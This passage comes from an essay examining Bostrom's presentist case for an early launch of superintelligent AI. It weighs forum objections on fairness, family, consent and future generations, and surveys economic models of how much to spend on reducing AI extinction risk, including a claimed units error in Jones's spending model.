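This argument is weaker against a claim about fairness. An 85-year-old may value the next year as much as a 20-year-old does, but has already had the chance of a full life. Bioethicists call the idea that everyone should have this chance "fair innings". In a footnote, Bostrom distinguishes this idea from the full cup view and says that a fair innings would presumably grow if living to 500 became normal. But nobody will have lived to 500 on the day of the launch, and a failure would deny young people even an ordinary lifespan. Someone could therefore accept all of Bostrom's claims about healthy old age and still give priority to the young.

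### Children and grandparents

The models so far assume that each person cares only about their own life. In a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours waiting. An old person might gain from an immediate launch but prefer a later one for a grandchild's sake. However, people also love their parents and grandparents, who may not have time to wait. He thinks the two concerns roughly cancel out.

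Suppose an 80-year-old has four 20-year-old grandchildren, and safety progress is 10% a year. If all five care only about the length of their own lives, the grandparent's launch threshold is 34% and each grandchild's is about zero. Adding their interests together gives a threshold of 9%. If all five care equally about one another, each will favour that 9% threshold. They then no longer disagree, but the best launch date for the family as a whole stays the same, as Bostrom expects.

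If the grandparent instead cares about all five equally but the grandchildren care only about themselves, adding up what everyone wants gives a threshold of about 5%. So concern for family favours delay if older people care more about the young than the young care about them, which seems likely in many families.

Bostrom adds that if a prioritarian gives extra weight to what old people want, some of that weight passes to the grandchildren they care about, which again favours waiting slightly longer.

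### A familiar world

Kulveit's point about an understandable world is harder to quantify. Even if AI explains the new world as well as Bostrom hopes, people might understand it and still dislike it. One reader of the forum version said that much of humanity is conservative about technologies that would transform society, and that some people would find biological immortality repellent. Another asked what the results would be if significant life extension had no value.

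Bostrom did not answer that question in the thread, but the answer follows from his formula. If launch leaves death rates unchanged, only quality of life matters, and the break-even risk is the same as for someone who cares only about the present moment. That risk is 50% if life becomes twice as good and zero if it stays the same. A person who wants neither a longer life nor a very different one therefore has no reason to accept any risk of extinction, although other people may have good reason to accept a large one.

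### Whether humanity survives

Bostrom told Kulveit that people's wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside. But living people have this wish, so a standard that counts their interests could include it. Haggstrom, who also cares about future generations, similarly objects that Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people alive today.

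The reader who recoded Bostrom's model also tried a much larger sacrifice than a tenth of life expectancy. People who would give up half of theirs for the sake of future generations would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. If the risk today were 20% or less, they could still expect more than 550 years of life. (With no safety progress, the sacrifice would achieve nothing.)

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, thinks most people do care about humanity's survival. He pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He was also confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to live happy lives.

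Bostrom replied that governments still come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive now, and often leave large debts to later generations. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people but said this is very different from indifference to extinction. He is right that the two differ, and the models assume complete indifference.

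Another commenter argued that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, citing falling birth rates and continued use of fossil fuels. The commenter also cited a finding by Stefan Schubert and colleagues that most people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity could recover from. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because participants did think that extinction should be prevented, and more of them saw it as uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

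### The case for putting living people first

Barnett (2026) defends a focus on people alive today in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He thinks faster AI development is justified largely because it would give billions of them better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. People often ask him why he doesn't consider effects over billions of years instead. He replies that, in his experience, people almost never ask this outside debates about AI.

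A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper took a similar position, arguing that if every possible future person counts, there could be so many of them that everyone now alive would count for almost nothing by comparison. The commenter would reject such a morality even if AI were more dangerous than it seems, but admitted that the case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low.

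This is a good objection to giving every possible person equal weight. It does not show that future people should have no weight, and many of Bostrom's critics want only a position between the two. Another commenter said that slower development could be better even for people alive now, because rapid progress might cause mass unemployment or concentrate power in a few hands.

### Earlier generations

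Habryka's most forceful objection was that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on very small chances of immortality. He thought humanity would probably have died out long ago, or at least grown much more slowly.

We can estimate how serious this problem is with the now-or-never formula. Suppose every generation has one chance in 10,000 of extending its members' lives from 40 more years to 1,400. That adds about seven weeks to the average person's life expectancy, which is enough to justify a risk of extinction of up to 0.34%. If each generation for the past 10,000 years had taken a risk just below that limit, with 25 years between generations, humanity would have had only about a one-in-four chance of surviving until today. The chance that any generation would have gained the longer lives is about 4%.

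A presentist could answer that earlier generations never had a technology with a real chance of curing ageing, and that advanced AI may be different. That explains why the reasoning did no harm in the past, but not why following it would have been right. Discounting at 3% a year helps more, because it lowers the acceptable risk in each generation to about 0.008% and raises humanity's chance of surviving all 400 gambles to about 97%. A committed presentist could also accept the result and argue that nobody is worse off for never having existed.

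Bostrom told Kulveit that he would not argue that the presentist view is correct, but said it may be one part of a more plausible view. He compares this to a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain with one another. He thinks it is useful to work out separately what each theory implies. When Habryka pressed him, he noted that he had done the same in earlier papers for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions.

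Studying one theory at a time is reasonable, but bargaining between theories could produce very different results from those in his tables. Waiting several years past the presentist optimum often reduces living people's life expectancy only slightly, and it can remove much of the danger to future generations. Members of a moral parliament who cared about both could therefore agree on a much later launch than the presentists would choose alone.

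Kulveit expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration without its qualifications, and Bostrom conceded this was plausible. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for such use of the paper. He argues that Bostrom can say he was only exploring one perspective, but that he chose to publish this analysis now and leave the other for a future that might never come.

### Killing people or letting them die

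In the models, a death in a failed launch counts as no worse than a death from old age during a delay, if the person loses the same number of years. Commenters on the forum version disagreed about this. One argued that blocking a cancer cure harms the patients who die without it, just as holding a surgeon at gunpoint harms the patient who needs the operation. Another said that people can sue a factory that gives them cancer, but nobody would think of suing a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure.

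A government that bans AI research is somewhere between the gunman and the scientist, since it uses force but mainly to prevent a danger to others. People who think killing is worse than failing to save can include this in the model that counts only length of life. If they give a year lost in a failed launch k times the weight of a year lost through delay, the launch threshold falls from p* to p*/k. If k is 2, Bostrom's threshold at 10% progress falls from 18.6% to 9.3%.

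### Consent

Haggstrom believes that most people would refuse to let developers take such a risk with their lives. If we asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey for this. The answers might depend on whether the question mentioned that everyone will eventually die anyway without such a chance.

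A defender of the models could say that people misunderstand their own interests, which Bostrom lists as one reason their stated preferences may differ from what would be best for them. Haggstrom calls acting on that reasoning paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people very long lives in return for a 95% chance of killing them all.

He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to banning superintelligence, which even he considers excessive. He asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not mention consent.

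Bostrom replied to a similar objection from Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. In the same way, the analysis can help whoever decides about AI without settling who that should be. Bostrom also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how various people might improve the outcome.

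The surgery comparison supports Haggstrom more than this reply suggests. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the patient will die without the operation and would very likely survive it. Bostrom could object that people who die during a delay did not consent to it either, but medicine requires consent for operating, not for leaving the patient alone.

A majority vote would also probably lead to a later launch than Bostrom's method, even if everyone voted selfishly. His method adds up expected years, so it gives more weight than a vote would to older people, who have the most to lose from a delay. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and people care only about the length of their own lives. Because the death rate of people alive today will rise from 0.76% as they age, the best wait for the world's population as a whole is 8.3 years. A 40-year-old,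 who is close to the median age of the world's adults, would wait 14 years at the death rates of rich countries. If two thirds of adults had to agree, the launch would have to suit people now in their early thirties, who would wait about 18 years. Higher death rates in poorer countries would shorten these waits, as would the hope of a much better life after launch.

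## Spending money to lower the risk

A patient who would accept a 20% chance of dying in surgery would still pay for a surgeon who could lower it to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks launching AI is worth a large risk of extinction may want to spend heavily on reducing that risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use one model to study both how much AI risk to accept and how much to pay to remove it. In the model, AI speeds up economic growth but may kill everyone at the start. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, the discount rate is 3% and AI brings 30% growth, a planner would accept a risk of up to 45% rather than give up AI. The planner would also pay 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a risk of only 10%. Even after that payment, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years, because 30% growth multiplies income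 by eight in that time. The planner is not a presentist, because the model counts an endless future. The model also assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, which no real spending could promise.

### Putting a price on a small risk

The value of a statistical life is based on what people give up for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys, purchases of products such as smoke alarms, and the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay.

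In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, as US government agencies typically do. Avoiding a 1% risk of death from AI is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time at roughly 5% of GDP a year.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones admits that the comparison has many limits, and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. Another problem is that the value of the precautions depends on the deaths they prevented, while the 0.3% includes only deaths that happened despite them. But Covid mostly killed old people, so people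 would lose more years of life from an equal risk from AI.

### How much a selfish person would spend

Jones models a typical person who gives no weight to future generations. AI arrives whatever this person does, and the danger comes all at once, after ten years. Until then, the person chooses how much of each year's income to spend on safety. Spending more reduces consumption now but raises the chance of surviving.

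The answer depends on how well money reduces the risk. Jones's main case starts with a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the total risk to 0.75%. If people spend G years' worth of GDP altogether, the remaining risk is

p = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^G

The table shows the best yearly spending in this case and when one assumption changes.

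| Assumption changed | Best spending each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
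| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

People spend the most on lowering the risk when money is moderately effective at doing so. They keep most of their money if spending it does little, and they need to spend less if it does a lot. Similarly, the best wait before launch in Bostrom's model is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

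### A problem with the units

These results conflict with the prices that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods, but it values a person's remaining life at 180, a figure in *years* of consumption. Life therefore counts for ten times as much as it should.

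With consistent units, the best spending is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP. It would also be zero in roughly five out of six simulations. (These corrections are calculations from Jones's formulas and do not appear in his paper.)

The case for spending is still strong if AI is more dangerous than Jones assumes. His model multiplies the risk by the value of life, so his published figures are correct for risks ten times as high. In his model, people should spend 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. The median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which he cites, were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 1% risk, spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile only if money reduces the risk more effectively than in his main case.

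### How effective is the money?

By Jones's formula, the first $100 billion of safety spending, about a third of 1% of US GDP, would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.999%. Early spending might well achieve more than that, because real safety work probably has some much better opportunities near the beginning, followed by much worse ones. The $100 billion comes to about $300 per American, a fair price for cutting the risk by 0.003 percentage points, which is less than three times the cut the formula gives. In slides from August 2025, Jones called this level of spending straightforward to justify, but he also marked his argument "incomplete so far" because it left open how well mitigation works.

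The economist Lashkari (2023) made the same point in slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (The date must be a mistake, since the slides discuss the 2025 paper.) For a rough estimate, Jones had assumed that spending 1% more on safety would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. Lashkari put two question marks beside that number. He called the paper "admirably bold" but thought it was less clear than with Covid what people would be buying.

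Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the danger affect both. He suggests allowing for people who dislike not knowing the odds and plan for the worst plausible ones. They could spend more if they are unsure how dangerous AI is, or less if they are unsure whether the money would help. They might also learn about both as AI develops, whereas Jones's typical person decides once.

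*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models these resources more concretely, as an AI company's computing power. The company starts with 50% of it in research on stronger models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. In one scenario, the company moves some computing power from customers to safety, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received while AI advances to the level of top experts. The chance that people lose control of AI falls from 75% to 51% or, with a lower starting risk, from 25% to 14%.

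Those numbers come from assumed risks, so they are not forecasts. But the stronger models arrive on the same dates as before, which matters a great deal to a presentist because nobody dies waiting for the extra safety. Gan finds that slowing research on stronger models is sometimes a cheaper way to free up computing power. But that comparison counts only the customer services lost to delay, and a presentist who expects AI to cure diseases would also count the people who die in the meantime.

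### Preventing catastrophes on an ordinary budget

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations count for nothing. They use the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use published estimates to put an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and that they think would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

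Such a cut would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test on the presentist view, even with cautious assumptions and without counting lives saved abroad. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

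The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, like Jones's effectiveness figures. Also, most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most about $10 billion to AI safety and governance. But by their cautious prices, spending $10 billion is worthwhile for Americans alive today if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by just one in 50,000.

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often defend such spending by citing the enormous number of people who could live later. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by living people for minuscule cuts in risk, which voters would never accept. They think an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce the risk to humanity's future by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure achieves less. Suppose one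 measure halves the chance that an engineered germ escapes, and another halves the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe. Either alone would cut a 1% risk by half a percentage point, but whichever comes second would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

People don't already spend this money, even if doing so is a good bargain, because each person or company would bear the full cost of its own efforts and receive a tiny share of the benefit. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race even though all would be better off slowing down. He suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research.

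### Why small risks do not settle large ones

The value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not agree to certain death for $10 million, and most people could not pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance. The price reflects people's current income and level of danger, and a large risk would change how much they value both money and safety.

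The reward for a successful launch is also mainly extra years of life, not money. At $250,000 a year, 40 years of life are worth $10 million and 1,400 years are worth $350 million. The break-even risk is still 97%, because the dollar value per year cancels out. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the tenth, which we can't learn from wages in dangerous jobs. A person can refuse a 1% risk of death for $50,000 and accept a 20% risk for centuries of healthy life without being inconsistent.

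Data on small risks can even be used to justify accepting large ones. Lashkari notes that when people's incomes rise by 10%, the value they put on a statistical life rises by about 5% to 10%. In Jones's framework, this implies a risk aversion over consumption of 0.3 to 0.8, well below the value of 2 in his spending model. In his earlier model, infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction if this value were below 1. But this conclusion extrapolates from ordinary differences in income to incomes far beyond any that people have experienced.

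The prospect of very long lives is the main reason to accept a high extinction risk, but it also makes reducing that risk much more valuable. Removing a percentage point of risk adds 14 years of life on average when survivors can expect 1,400 years, compared with 0.4 when they can expect 40. The difference is smaller with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, but the amount Jones's typical person would pay for that reduction still rises from $100,000 to about $360,000.

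### Buying faster safety progress

Bostrom's models take the rate of safety progress as given. If spending raises that rate, the launch threshold, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), falls. The table uses his death rates and counts only length of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% | Expected life if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
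| 5% | 32% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 774 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 1,059 years |

Suppose the risk is 50%, and extra spending doubles its yearly fall from 10% to 20%. People then launch two years sooner and face half the risk when they do, so in this case spending on safety is compatible with wanting an early launch.

If the risk is already down to 20%, people who would have launched after eight months wait about two and a half years longer with the same spending, because each year of research achieves more. At today's death rate of 0.76%, the risk threshold for launching falls from about 6% to 3%. People who would launch at a 19% risk when research is slow therefore need not accept that risk when they could pay to speed the research up.
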